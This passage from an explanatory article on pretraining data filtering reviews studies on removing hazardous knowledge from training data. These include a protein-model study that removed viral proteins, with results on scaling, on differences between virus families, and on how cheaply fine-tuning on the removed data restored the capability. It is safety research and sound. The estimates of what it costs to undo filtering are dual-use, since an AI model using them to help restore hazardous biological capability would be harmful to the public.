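However, random flips scatter the surviving tokens evenly across medicine, while a real filter's misses tend to cluster in certain topics or kinds of document. A single medical word left in a sentence also rarely states a fact. The experiment shows that errors weaken filtering, but it can't show how many surviving copies of a fact are too many.

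### Larger models

In these experiments, the slowdown from filtering grew with model size, so by this measure filtering worked better on larger models. The researchers warn that the trend could reverse if much more capable models can learn from the few samples the filter misses, and they call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute published in October, found the same trend in a different kind of model. The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, which are strings of letters that stand for amino acids. They removed viral proteins from the training data and then tested how closely the models' rankings of mutation effects matched laboratory measurements.

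Filtering had no statistically significant effect on this task in models with 150 million parameters or fewer. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the average correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins by 0.124 (a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking). Performance on other proteins barely changed.

The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones did. Between the smallest size and the largest, correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model and by 0.071 for the filtered one. A larger filtered model can therefore be more capable than a smaller filtered model even if it is further behind its unfiltered counterpart. Someone worried about misuse would care about the filtered model's absolute capability as well as the gap.

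The average also hides large differences between virus families. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. A single score for a language model's hazardous knowledge could hide similar differences between facts.

This study provides little evidence about copies that survive filtering, because the researchers used database labels to decide what to remove and probably missed few viral proteins. The filtered models more likely improved by learning patterns that viral proteins share with other proteins. A language model may likewise improve on a filtered subject by learning more about related subjects.

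The filter was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the removed sequences. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict viral sequences cost 47 to 79 US dollars in computing time. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, this took roughly a billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in the original training.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted similar retraining for up to 10,000 steps, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a run of that length costs only about $50. In both cases, the attacker needs the removed material. Getting it may be a bigger obstacle than the computing, since O'Brien and colleagues relied on a dataset and test questions that cost more than $200,000 to make.

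There is less evidence from models close to the state of the art, and their scores could be harder to interpret. Suppose a developer removes text about cyberattacks from the training data of a strong coding model, and the model still does well on a hacking test. It may have learned hacking techniques from copies that survived the filter, but general coding skill could explain the score just as well, because a model that understands how software works can find some vulnerabilities without having read about attacks.

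### The missing experiment

No published study has compared how many copies of each fact survive filtering with how well the filtered model knows that fact. Researchers could do this with a harmless subject such as medicine. They would list several thousand facts, count the documents that state each one before and after filtering, and train one model on each version of the corpus. Then they would test every fact in several phrasings, without multiple-choice options, and compare accuracy for facts with no surviving copies, one copy, ten copies and so on.

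The model's accuracy on facts with no surviving documents would show how often it guesses or infers the right answer. But the facts with the most surviving documents would mostly be those that were common before filtering, which may be easier to guess. To separate the effect of surviving documents from that of guessability, the researchers could also invent some facts and add them to the corpus before filtering. Each fact would appear in between one and several thousand documents, written as papers, news stories and forum posts, and the filter would determine how many of them remained. Chang and colleagues and Gaber and colleagues didn't put their invented facts through a hazard filter, so they couldn't observe which documents a filter would miss.

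A smaller version wouldn't require new training, because O'Brien and colleagues have published their models, unfiltered pretraining text and filtering code. Another team could rerun the filter and count the surviving copies of the answers to the 1,076 cloze questions. But the unfiltered model had learned only about 160 of those answers, so a more capable pair of models would give a clearer result.

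The most useful comparison would plot each model's accuracy against the number of copies of a fact it had read. If the filtered and unfiltered models followed the same curve, a developer could estimate a filtered model's accuracy from the number of surviving copies. If the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one at the same number of copies, it would probably be getting some answers from related knowledge, and removing more copies of the facts would help less than expected.
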